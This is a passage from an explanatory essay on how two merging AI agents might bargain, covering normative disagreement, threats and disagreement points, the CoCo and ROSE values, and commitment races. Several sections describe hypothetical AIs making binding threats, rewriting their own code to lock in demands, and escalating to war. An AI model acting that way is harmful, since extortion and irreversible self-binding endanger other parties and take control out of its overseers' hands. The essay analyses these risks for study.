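In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) explain why this works better in some problems than others. In a symmetric problem, a fair coin toss between the efficient outcomes gives both players the same expected payoff, and every impartial measure of their joint welfare favours it. An asymmetric problem may have no such outcome, and A and B could define an equal split in several ways. Equal weights give A 0.5 and B 0.75, equal payoffs give each of them 0.618, and equal shares of the resources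 give A 0.707 and B 0.5. A and B rank these three splits in opposite orders.

AIs trained on similar human writing might still find the same split natural. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) took a step towards testing this by showing people the proposals that rival compromise rules generate, asking which seemed better, and comparing language models' answers with theirs. A strong shared intuition could settle the terms, as any rule built into both agents would. But an agent that recognised the split as a focal point could still hold out for a better one if it expected the other to give way.

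### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues also tested what happens when separately trained agents follow different rules. Their learning systems were small and are now well behind the state of the art, but the games were asymmetric and the agents ranked the efficient outcomes differently, as merging agents would.

In one game, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert.

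| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the largest total payoff, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most, and a fair coin toss between them gives the largest product of expected payoffs. Each choice can be defended on a reasonable principle. The other asymmetric game was a version of the Coin Game in which the players could collect some coins only by moving onto them together, while each could collect certain others alone. Collecting coins together gave the largest total but favoured one player. For comparison, the researchers used the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, which both have one obvious way to cooperate.

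They trained two kinds of agent. The first, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), takes account of how its own behaviour will change what its opponent learns. It has no built-in principle of fairness. The second, a form of Tit-for-Tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a welfare function chosen by its designer, and it punishes an opponent that departs from that policy. The welfare function was either the sum of the players' rewards or that sum minus a penalty for inequality. The Tit-for-Tat agents fully knew both players' rewards.

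In the two comparison games, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the asymmetric games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if both followed the same welfare function, and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA agents had the same problem in the concert game even without an explicit welfare function, because some pairs had learned to coordinate on one concert and some on the other.

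The researchers scored each pairing in the asymmetric Coin Game from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions. In the next table, "either" describes an agent that accepts both functions.

| Player 1's welfare function | Player 2: sum | Player 2: inequality-averse | Player 2: either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
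| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation nearly collapsed, to 0.12, when player 1 maximised the sum and player 2 cared about inequality, but the score was 0.92 with the principles reversed. This is probably because player 1 gained more from the shared coins. An inequality-averse player 2 would sometimes take a coin alone to reduce the gap, and a player 1 that cared only about the sum would treat this as cheating and punish it. With the principles reversed, player 2 would have had no reason to take a coin alone, and player 1 would have allowed it. Different principles can therefore be harmless if neither agent claims more than the other is willing to give.

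Stastny and colleagues call the agents that accepted either principle "norm-adaptive". Such an agent starts with one welfare function from its list. If its opponent seems to be following another function on the list, the agent picks again at random instead of punishing. It treats behaviour as cheating only if it fits no function on the list. The worst score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when player 2 was adaptive, and to 0.91 when player 1 was. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

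However, flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts both welfare functions will follow the inequality-averse one whenever it meets an agent that accepts only that one. Stastny and colleagues prove more generally that if two principles clash, a policy that does well enough against followers of both can't be an equilibrium strategy, because some opponent could exploit it.

These agents knew each other's rewards but couldn't read each other's programs, so they had to infer from behaviour which principle the other was following. With readable code, they could have compared their lists of acceptable principles before playing, and two agents with a principle in common could have adopted it and avoided the early rounds of mismatched play. But if an agent's code lists several acceptable principles, a stubborn opponent can also see how far that agent will give way, so each designer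 has a reason to list only the principle that favours its own agent.

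## Disagreement points and threats

In the running example so far, A and B both get 0 if they don't merge. Premise 2 assumes they can learn such facts by reading each other's code. But the disagreement point depends partly on what the agents would do if the talks failed, and they can choose this with the talks in mind. B could get a better deal under the Nash solution by preparing either to do well alone or to harm A. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

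| What happens without a merger | Disagreement point | Nash solution | A's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both get nothing | 0, 0 | 0.577, 0.667 | 0.536 |
| B does fairly well alone | 0, 0.4 | 0.447, 0.8 | 0.472 |
| B harms A at no cost to itself | −0.5, 0 | 0.434, 0.811 | 0.465 |
| B harms A at a cost of 0.1 to itself | −0.5, −0.1 | 0.461, 0.787 | 0.480 |

### Outside options

An outside option is what an agent can get by leaving the talks and acting alone. For instance, B might control resources that would give it 0.4 without A's help. Whether this option improves B's deal depends on how the talks would end.

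If the agents play Rubinstein's game with a risk of breakdown, and a breakdown leaves A with 0 and B with 0.4, their offers converge on the division in the second row of the table. The successor then spends a fifth of the resources on A's goal instead of a third.

Now suppose that talks never break down by accident, that equal impatience drives the agents to agree, and that B gets 0.4 only if it decides to walk out. Without that option, they would settle on 0.577 for A and 0.667 for B. Walking out would leave B with 0.4 instead of 0.667, so A has no reason to believe that B would do it and needn't improve its offer. If B could get 0.7 alone, A would have to offer 0.7 and would keep 0.548.

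Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticised economists for naively treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. Their analysis predicts that an outside option won't affect the deal unless a bargainer would take it, and this prediction did well in their experiment. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, use axioms to reach a similar view of larger negotiations. What a smaller group could get by itself limits the deals its members will accept, but it doesn't enter the formula as a disagreement payoff.

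A and B could therefore learn from each other's code exactly what B would get on its own and still disagree about whether that entitles B to a higher weight.

### Threats

Unlike an outside option, a threat works by making the other side worse off. In the third row of the table, B can reduce A's payoff to −0.5 if the talks fail. The Nash solution then maximises (x + 0.5)(1 − x²), which gives B 0.811. B gets slightly more from this threat than from an outside option of 0.4, even though B would gain nothing by harming A.

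B still gains from the threat if carrying it out would leave B 0.1 worse off, and this holds for any loss below about 0.577. Under the Nash solution, B gains from a threat if the harm to A multiplied by A's original merger weight is greater than B's loss multiplied by B's original merger weight. Here the harm to A is 0.5 and the weights are 0.536 for A and 0.464 for B, so the two products are equal, at about 0.268, when B's loss is about 0.577. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, likewise rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt its target more than it hurts the side that carries it out.

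The threat that would harm only A also raises B's payoff under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but by less. The payoffs move from 0.618 each to 0.549 for A and 0.699 for B, and A's weight falls from 0.553 to 0.523.

A could respond with a threat of its own. If each agent can reduce the other's payoff to −0.5 without lowering its own, the Nash solution gives A 0.560 and B 0.687, close to what they would get with no threats. But failing to agree would now be much worse for both. Neither agent can safely give up its threat alone. For example, A would drop to 0.434 if it did so while B kept its threat.

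### Nash's threat game

Economists have long distinguished bargaining problems with fixed threats from those with variable threats. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote a definition by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. With fixed threats, the situation determines what happens if the players don't agree, whereas with variable threats, each player can choose a way to retaliate and commit to it. Nash's 1950 paper covered only fixed threats, and premise 2 also assumes that threats are fixed.

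Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to variable threats. The model has two stages:

1. Each player independently chooses a threat, which may involve randomising. The payoffs that would result if both carried out their threats become the disagreement point.
2. The players divide the gains according to the Nash solution for that disagreement point.

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) explains why each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of the first stage, even though there may be several equilibrium threats. Every pair of threats leads to a point on the Pareto frontier, so any change of threat that helps one player hurts the other.

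This could rescue premise 2. The agents couldn't read the disagreement point from the code, but if they knew what harm each could do, they could calculate which threats each would choose. However, the calculation assumes that they will use the Nash solution in the second stage, so it can't help them choose between that rule and another. It also assumes that they are bound to carry out their threats. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi describes Nash's cooperative games as ones in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats.

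Abreu and Pearce's own model gives Nash's answer more support. Two players take actions that affect each other's payoffs while they negotiate, and either can accept the other's offer at any time. Each has a small chance of being an inflexible type, which sticks to a fixed strategy. A flexible player starts by imitating one of these types, then waits for the other player to give in. A player does better by making a moderate demand and choosing an action that hurts the opponent without hurting itself too much. Suppose the inflexible types on each side include one that demands its payoff from Nash's threat game and carries out the matching threat. Then both players' expected payoffs approach Nash's answer as the chance of inflexibility shrinks towards zero.

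This result depends on the opponent's uncertainty, because a flexible player can gain by imitating an inflexible one only if its opponent can't tell them apart. Source-code transparency would remove that uncertainty. If A could read in B's code that B would eventually give in, A would just wait. Without any inflexible types, many efficient divisions are equilibria of the same game.

### Credible threats and credible refusals

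In the fourth row of the table, carrying out the threat reduces B's payoff by 0.1, so once the talks have failed, B would do better to leave A alone. A human negotiator in A's position might therefore call B's bluff. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, consider enforcing threats more of a problem in Nash's one-off game than in a repeated one, where players can take hostile actions while still negotiating.

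Visible code can make a threat credible. Slantchev's lecture lists reducing one's own freedom of action as a way to make a commitment credible. If B's program attacks whenever A refuses B's terms, and B can't change the program, A can read the code to verify that B isn't bluffing.

But A can use the same method to make a refusal credible. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict and advanced AI notes that credibility matters both for commitments to carry out threats and for commitments to refuse them. A's program might reject any offer below 0.577, the payoff A would have received without the threat, whatever B has prepared. The next table shows the results when the threat lowers B's payoff by 0.1, with A's payoff listed first.

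| | A's program gives in to threats | A's program refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's program makes no threat | 0.577, 0.667 | 0.577, 0.667 |
| B's program makes a binding threat | 0.461, 0.787 | −0.5, −0.1 |

Two of the four combinations are equilibria. In one, B threatens and A's program gives in. In the other, A's program refuses and B makes no threat, because B does better without one and A loses nothing by refusing. Each agent can verify which program the other has, but this doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. A wants B to choose its program after reading A's refusal, and B wants A to choose after reading B's threat.

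### How the CoCo value rewards destructive power

Agents that wanted to avoid such a confrontation could adopt a rule that takes each side's power into account without anyone having to make a threat. The best developed rule of this kind is the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, which applies when players can pay each other in money and each values every dollar equally. Kalai and Kalai show that the main solutions with variable threats all coincide with it in that case. They consider such a rule necessary because games with binding contracts have so many equilibria, as the commitment folk theorem implies.

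Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate the rule with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor 1 at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
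| Vendor 1 at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 in total. They could make $680 if vendor 2 went to the airport instead. The CoCo value divides this $680 by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each vendor gets the average of their payoffs, which is at most $340. In the competitive part, each vendor gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Vendor 1 can secure $100 in this part by going to the beach, and vendor 2 can hold it to $100 by going to the beach too. Adding the two parts gives vendor 1 $440 and vendor 2 $240. Vendor 1 therefore takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 to stay at the airport.

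This deal seems reasonable and involves no hostility, since each vendor's fallback is what it would do anyway. But if vendor 2 acquires a way to destroy $100 of vendor 1's income at no cost to itself, vendor 1 can secure only $50 in the competitive part. The CoCo value changes to $390 for vendor 1 and $290 for vendor 2, so vendor 2 gains $50 without destroying any income.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor makes this objection in general terms in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. If one player gains an option that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value gives the first player an extra $500. Players who expect to use the rule therefore have a reason to invent ever worse ways to hurt each other. Merging AIs that did this would use up resources they could otherwise have given to the successor.

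Some theorists don't see sensitivity to threats as a defect. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, assume as an axiom that all players get the same amount if no group has an effective threat, which allows unequal shares when some group has one. In the published version, *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), their value for two-player games is the CoCo value.

Diffractor traces the problem to one of Kalai and Kalai's five axioms, which requires that gaining an option never lowers a player's value. Kalai and Kalai defend it by arguing that an arbitrator shouldn't punish players for revealing what they can do. Diffractor's counterexample is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, a sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel gives the driver another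 option, but the opponent may now reasonably demand that the driver sometimes swerve, which leaves the driver worse off.

Diffractor first suggested that the disagreement point should be an equilibrium, so that each side's fallback is its best response to the other's. An agent would then ignore a threat that the other side adopted only to influence the talks. But a game can have many equilibria, some better for one player and some for the other, so the players would have to bargain over which one to use.

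### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. Its basic idea is that each player should give the other just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other, compared with simply pursuing its own interests.

The simplest case has two players, Alice and Bob. Bob chooses an action, while Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob has three options.

| Bob's action | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
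| --- | --- | --- |
| His own favourite | $10 | $40 |
| The best for both combined | $70 | $30 |
| His favourite, plus harm to Alice | −$90 | $40 |

Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob $10 to choose the second action. Bob ends up with $40, as much as he could have got by ignoring her, and Alice keeps $60. In practice she might add a cent to give Bob a reason to agree. The third action doesn't change these payoffs. Under the CoCo value, Bob would get $65 without the third action and $115 with it, leaving Alice with −$15.

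Diffractor proves that in the simple case, this is the only solution that meets five conditions. The deal must be efficient, and each player must get at least what it can guarantee itself. Adding a duplicate of an existing action must change nothing. Giving Bob more actions must never make him worse off. Giving each player a button that destroys the other's payoff without reducing its own must not affect the deal. With the numbers above, the proof goes as follows.

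1. Start with a game in which Bob has only the second action and a special button that gives Alice $60 and himself $40. Alice can guarantee herself $60 by refusing to pay, and Bob can guarantee himself $40. No deal is worth more than $100 in total, so they must get exactly these amounts.
2. Give Bob buttons that destroy payoffs. By the last condition, the deal stays the same.
3. Add Bob's first and third actions. He could already produce the same results by pressing the special button and destroying some of Alice's payoff, so these are duplicates and the deal stays the same.
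4. Remove the special button and the destructive ones. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than $40, but his favourite action still guarantees him $40. Efficiency then gives Alice the remaining $60.

When both players can act, the ROSE value averages two imaginary negotiations, one with each player moving first. If vendor 1 moves first, it commits to the beach. Vendor 2 could make $100 by following, so vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $20 to go to the airport, leaving vendor 1 with $580 and vendor 2 with $100. If vendor 2 moves first, it commits to the beach. Vendor 1 could make $300 by joining it, so vendor 2 could pay vendor 1 $60 to stay at the airport and keep $140. Vendor 1 then proposes the better plan, worth $680 in total, guarantees vendor 2 its $140 and keeps $540. The averages are $560 for vendor 1 and $120 for vendor 2.

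Vendor 2's weapon has no effect on these figures. If vendor 2 commits to using it, the most that vendor 1 could make and the total available both fall by $100, so vendor 2 can't extract any more. Yet vendor 2 gets only $120, whereas the CoCo value would give it $240 even without a weapon. A rule that resists threats can still favour one side, so two agents that both disapprove of extortion could disagree about whether to use this rule.

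### ROSE points without money

A and B have no common currency, but the merger weights at each point on the frontier can serve as an exchange rate. Suppose the agents could pay each other at the rate given by the weights at a ROSE point. Averaging the outcome when A claims its maximum first with the outcome when B does would then give that same ROSE point.

In the running example, the only ROSE point gives A 0.667 and B 0.556. B loses 4/3 of a unit there for each unit A gains. At this rate, B would get 0.111 if A got its maximum of 1, and A would get 0.333 if B got its maximum of 1. The average of these two outcomes is the ROSE point. A's merger weight is 0.571, higher than under either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

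| What happens without a merger | Nash solution | ROSE point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both get 0 | 0.577, 0.667 | 0.667, 0.556 |
| B gets 0.4 alone | 0.447, 0.8 | 0.516, 0.733 |
| B reduces A to −0.5 at no cost | 0.434, 0.811 | 0.667, 0.556 |

The ROSE point changes with B's outside option but not with B's threat. An outside option of 0.4 lowers the most that A can claim, because B would reject any deal that gives it less. The threat doesn't raise the most that B can claim, because B could already claim its maximum of 1 when A's fallback was 0.

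B can still gain by destroying a good fallback of A's. If A could get 0.4 alone, the ROSE point would give A 0.739. If B reduced that 0.4 to 0, A's payoff would fall back to 0.667.

Diffractor also acknowledges that the uniqueness proof covers only the simple case, and that extending it to games where both players can act requires less obvious conditions. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points (one example has three), and two agents that prefer different ones would have to bargain again. Diffractor suggests that repeated rounds of bargaining might quickly narrow the difference, but hasn't worked out what would happen if the agents disagreed in those rounds.

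Conditional threats are a more serious problem. The destructive buttons in the proof do the same harm whatever the target does. An agent could instead prepare an action that harms the target if it acts in its own interest and spares it if it gives way. The ROSE value rewards this to some extent, but the reward depends on how much the threat could extract from the target, not on how much damage it could do, so making a threat ten times worse needn't increase the reward. If both sides developed such threats fully, the result would resemble a coin toss over who gets its favourite outcome, which in the running example would be worth only 0.5 to each agent. Diffractor later reported finding another rule that avoids conditional threats, but said it needed a lot more work.

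### Telling bargaining from extortion

Any rule that rewards bargaining but not extortion needs a baseline, a view about what each side would do, or should do, if it weren't trying to influence the other. An action counts as a threat if it would leave the other side worse off than it would be under that baseline. If the agents don't agree on a baseline, one can see a demand as ordinary bargaining while the other sees it as extortion.

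In a discussion of the ROSE value, one commenter asked how an honest baker could make a living. Bob has baked a loaf and doesn't care whether he gives it to Alice, who values it at $5, or throws it away. Under the CoCo value, she pays $2.50. Under the ROSE value, she pays only a cent, because throwing the loaf away gains Bob nothing and serves only to pressure her. The commenter's solution was for Bob to phone Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, leaving them unused is in his own interest, so Alice has to cover their cost. Bob's bargaining position therefore depends on whether the disagreement point is measured from before or after he bakes. Two AIs could have the same argument about whether to measure it from before or after one of them built its factories or weapons.

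Diffractor's proposed test, whether an agent's fallback is its best response if the talks fail, doesn't fully settle the matter either. A commenter objected that an agent choosing its whole policy in advance might sincerely choose to drive straight in Chicken, because this makes its opponent swerve. The fallback would then be part of a policy that does serve the agent's goals. The commenter also noted that agents would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. If B's designers gave it a mild preference for destroying A's factories, the attack would pass the test as B's best response.

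One could instead define the baseline as whatever happens when talks fail. Nobody observes that outcome if the agents reach a deal, but transparency helps because A could run B's program in a simulation where the talks have failed. A could even test whether B would still attack if A had no way of responding to threats. However, B's designers knew that others would read the program, and they may have written its behaviour after failed talks with those readers in mind. A would therefore learn what B would do, but not whether to treat that behaviour as a legitimate baseline.

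Agents that refuse to give in to threats can also clash with each other. Suppose that without a merger, B would seize disputed territory and get 0.4. B regards this as an ordinary outside option and demands the 0.8 that the Nash solution then gives it. A regards the seizure as a threat, sets B's baseline at 0 and insists on the 0.577 that the solution then gives A. The successor would need 113% of the resources to satisfy both agents, with 80% going to B and 33% to A. Both agents use the Nash solution, know the facts and refuse to reward extortion, but they can't merge until one of them accepts the other's baseline.

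## Committing to terms before reading the other's code

The argument that transparency settles the terms works best if A and B read each other's code first and commit to a deal afterwards. But an AI that expects others to read its code can rewrite it beforehand. If B makes itself unable to accept less than 0.8, A will find this limit in B's code and have to treat it as a fact, like the size of B's resources. The agents would then have settled the merger weights, or made a merger impossible, before either read the other's code.

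Human negotiators use weaker versions of this tactic. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) takes a tactical approach to bargaining, and *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) describes Schelling's view of it as a struggle to convince the other side that one is committed. In Pei's example, a union leader repeatedly promises to resign unless wages rise by 50%, and then finds it very hard to accept much less. The leader can still back down and face the consequences, whereas an AI might be able to remove its own option to back down.

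### Why agents might race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers two agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about.

1. Each agent gives way to an opponent that has already bound itself. If A learns that B can't accept less than 0.99, A can have 0.1 or nothing, so it takes 0.1.
2. Each agent can foresee this, so each gains by binding itself before the other does.
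3. "Before" refers to knowledge, not to the calendar. An agent that commits without knowing about its opponent's commitment hasn't given way to it, even if it commits years later.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little about the other, although both would do better if both waited and learned more.
5. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments, and then neither can back down.

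Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless they care enough about their reputation.

In his main example, which involves no greed, two AIs think for a while about game theory, then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and end up in all-out war.

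In the running example, if A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each sees the other as a bully, although their demands exceed the available resources by only about 5%. If each had chosen the other's solution, A would have demanded 0.577 and B 0.618, and a successor could have satisfied both with 5% of the resources left over. Neither agent knew which of these cases it would face when it chose its rule.

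In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example with more aggressive agents. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment.

How often this happens depends on the size of the demand. Suppose the AIs would share the resource equally if neither locked in a demand, an AI that hasn't locked in accepts the demand of one that has, and a clash leaves both with nothing. If neither sees the other's choice before making its own, there is an equilibrium in which each locks in with the probability shown here.

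| Demand an AI can lock in | Chance that each AI locks in | Chance of a clash | Average share for each AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% | 4% | 48% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 18% |

An AI that locks in a demand for 60% gains 10 percentage points if the other hasn't locked in and loses 40 if the other has. The expected gain and loss are equal when the other locks in a fifth of the time. The game also has equilibria in which one AI always locks in and the other never does. No value is lost in those equilibria, but each AI would want to be the one that locks in.

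AIs that could commit to any demand would demand the whole surplus. Pei explains why players never commit to less in a single round of bargaining where commitment has a small cost. Instead of committing to 80%, a player could commit to 100% with probability 0.8 and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, this also yields 80% on average, plus whatever the player gets when it stays flexible, and it leads to fewer clashes with a committed opponent. If commitment costs 1% of the surplus and flexible players would share equally, there is an equilibrium in which each player demands everything 98% of the time, so they clash 96% of the time.

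Pei's main result is more hopeful. If the players bargain repeatedly, and each division becomes the default for the next round, they have equilibria in which both commit to an equal share in almost every round. This requires that the players be patient and that committing reduce their payoffs only slightly. But two agents merge only once, so A and B would have no later rounds in which to benefit from a fair precedent.

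Commitments that wear off are also less dangerous. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two sides that first commit to incompatible offers and reach agreement once one side's commitment has decayed. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster. An AI that commits permanently loses this way out of a clash unless it has also provided for renegotiation.

One objection is that AIs clever enough to be dangerous would see the disaster coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit early, perhaps before they are clever in the relevant ways. His example is a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't bind herself to do it.

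Another objection is that humans rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, that others will find the commitment easier to believe, and that an AI may worry less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

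### How transparency affects the race

Transparency makes early commitment worthwhile. If A couldn't read B's code, B would gain nothing by rewriting it to commit to terms, because A would act the same way regardless. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists commitment races among the dangers of giving AIs credible ways to commit, but also notes that the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully.

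But transparency also lets A's program respond to B's commitments, for instance by refusing to deal if B has locked in a high demand. As with refusing threats, A has to adopt this policy before it learns what B has done, so A is also racing to commit first.

Some commenters on Kokotajlo's post thought conditional commitments would solve the problem, since an agent can write exceptions for cases it hasn't yet understood. Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to decide which exceptions to include. That takes time, and meanwhile the agent may realise that some opponents will threaten it whatever it does, and make an exception for them. Another commenter suggested committing to agree on the facts with any future partner and then apply an acceptable bargaining rule. This would protect agents from binding themselves to mistaken beliefs, but the commenter acknowledged that agents would still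 have to choose which rules to accept.

In practice, A may read B's commitments imperfectly. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a player who claims part of a pie and a responder who sees the claim only with some error. The responder can accept the claim or start a conflict that leaves both with nothing. Both know each other's preferences, so neither has the kind of private information that spoils the used-car sale.

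Conflict still occurs. If the responder accepted every claim, the claimant would take so much that the responder would be better off fighting. The responder must therefore refuse claims that look too large, and because of the errors it will sometimes refuse one that it would have accepted if it had seen it clearly. The next table applies Wolitzky's formula to errors that follow a bell curve, in the equilibrium with the least conflict.

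| Typical error in reading the claim (standard deviation) | Chance of agreement |
| --- | --- |
| 1% of the pie | 99.7% |
| 10% of the pie | 95% |
| 50% of the pie | 70% |
| 100% of the pie | 38% |

The claimant can't solve this by announcing its claim, since a greedier claimant would make the same announcement. Reading the code more accurately reduces conflict, but only the claimant benefits. Because the claimant moves first and takes the full amount being divided, the responder gets nothing on average at any level of accuracy.

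Wolitzky finds that when players take turns making claims, each does better if its own claims are clearer to its opponent and the opponent's claims are less clear to it. One of Wolitzky's examples is a firm whose skilled lawyers can write clear contracts and whose chief executive is busy enough to credibly ignore counteroffers. An AI might similarly publish its own code and refuse to read anyone else's. Source-code transparency lets agents read each other's code, but an agent may prefer not to if it would concede in response to what it read.

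A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested the same for Chicken, arguing that a driver who visibly wears a blindfold gives the other driver no reason to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, and that two drivers who misjudge each other's precautions can still crash.

### Refusing some unfair offers

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would race to commit first. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he considers the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, which is worse than proposing an even split, however early the proposer committed to the demand.

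In the running example, suppose A thinks 0.618 each is fair and B makes a binding demand. A accepts with probability just under 0.618 divided by B's demand.

| B's demand | A's payoff if it accepts | Chance that A accepts | B's average payoff | A's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.618 | 0.618 | 100% | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.667 | 0.577 | 92.7% | just under 0.618 | 0.535 |
| 0.8 | 0.447 | 77.3% | just under 0.618 | 0.345 |
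| 0.99 | 0.1 | 62.4% | just under 0.618 | 0.062 |

If B demands its Nash payoff of 0.667, the merger fails about 7% of the time, leaving both agents with nothing. This is far better than the certain war in Kokotajlo's example, which starts from the same disagreement. Likewise, if A proposed 0.618 for itself and B thought A deserved only 0.577, B would accept about 93% of the time.

These failures are a real loss, and the rule prevents them only if B anticipates A's policy. If B bound itself without considering that A might refuse, A has nothing left to deter. A would then get 0.577 by accepting for certain, but only 0.535 on average by following the rule. A must therefore be an agent that sticks to its policy even when giving way would get it more. Kokotajlo agrees that such agents would probably handle these cases well, but they fall outside his definition of consequentialists. He worries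 that developers will build AIs that just choose the best response to whatever they find, since this is rational by standard accounts.

B might try to get around the rule by turning itself into something that can't negotiate, or by sending a representative with no authority to change the terms. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) calls such opponents "boulders" and compares the representative to customer service staff whose job is to send people away empty-handed. It answers that an agent can avoid making decisions in a way that encourages others to become boulders. A would refuse the boulder's terms as often as it would have refused B's.

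A harder objection is that B can use the same reasoning against A. B's program could check what A considers fair and punish A according to how far this is from the Nash solution. If A responded to incentives, it would then adopt B's standard. Yudkowsky answers that smart agents would ignore such attempts to gain an advantage by reasoning one level higher, so nobody would benefit from them. The critic who raised the objection accepted that an AI could follow this policy but asked why most AIs would. The policy already contains a view of fairness, and an AI that expected others to give way might prefer to be stubborn.

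Dai wasn't convinced either. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and could see what Yudkowsky would do in one particular game but not how to turn this into a general theory of decision-making, even an informal one. Dai thought it equally plausible that agents would try to win commitment races by being as clever as they could, or would end up with a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

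*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises and generalises an earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. But each player starts with its own set. A and B can use a theory of this kind to decide how to treat an opponent with a different idea of fairness, but not to decide which idea of fairness to have.

### Settling for less and rewarding cooperation

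The earlier version, from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), avoids random refusals. Two agents that know each other's source code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, but your opponent thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. Accepting that split would encourage opponents to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. You can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for your opponent, because your opponent then gets less than the 12 it could have had by accepting your standard.

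In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other thinks it deserves. In the running example, A would get the 0.577 that B considers fair for A, and B would get the 0.618 that A considers fair for B. About 5% of the resources would go unused, but the merger would never fail. Compared with probabilistic refusal, B would do about as well and A would do better.

The weakness of Armstrong's rule is that each player's standard affects only the other's payoff. A could adopt a harsher view of what B deserves, or threaten to, without reducing its own payoff, and it would have no reason to be generous. Yudkowsky's version gives players a reason to be generous, because a player gets less the further its standard is from the other's. One commenter calculated that if these penalties became very small, the result would approach Armstrong's.

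A proposal from another online discussion is to reward programs that are easy to recognize as cooperative. Alice and Bob write programs to play Chicken. The programs first look for an outcome that both consider best overall, such as a fair coin toss to decide who swerves. If they don't find one, Alice's program keeps Bob's expected payoff slightly below what he would have got under her idea of the best outcome, and maximizes her own payoff within that limit. Bob therefore does best by writing a program that clearly follows Alice's idea, and he gains nothing by hiding his program's reasoning or refusing to read hers.

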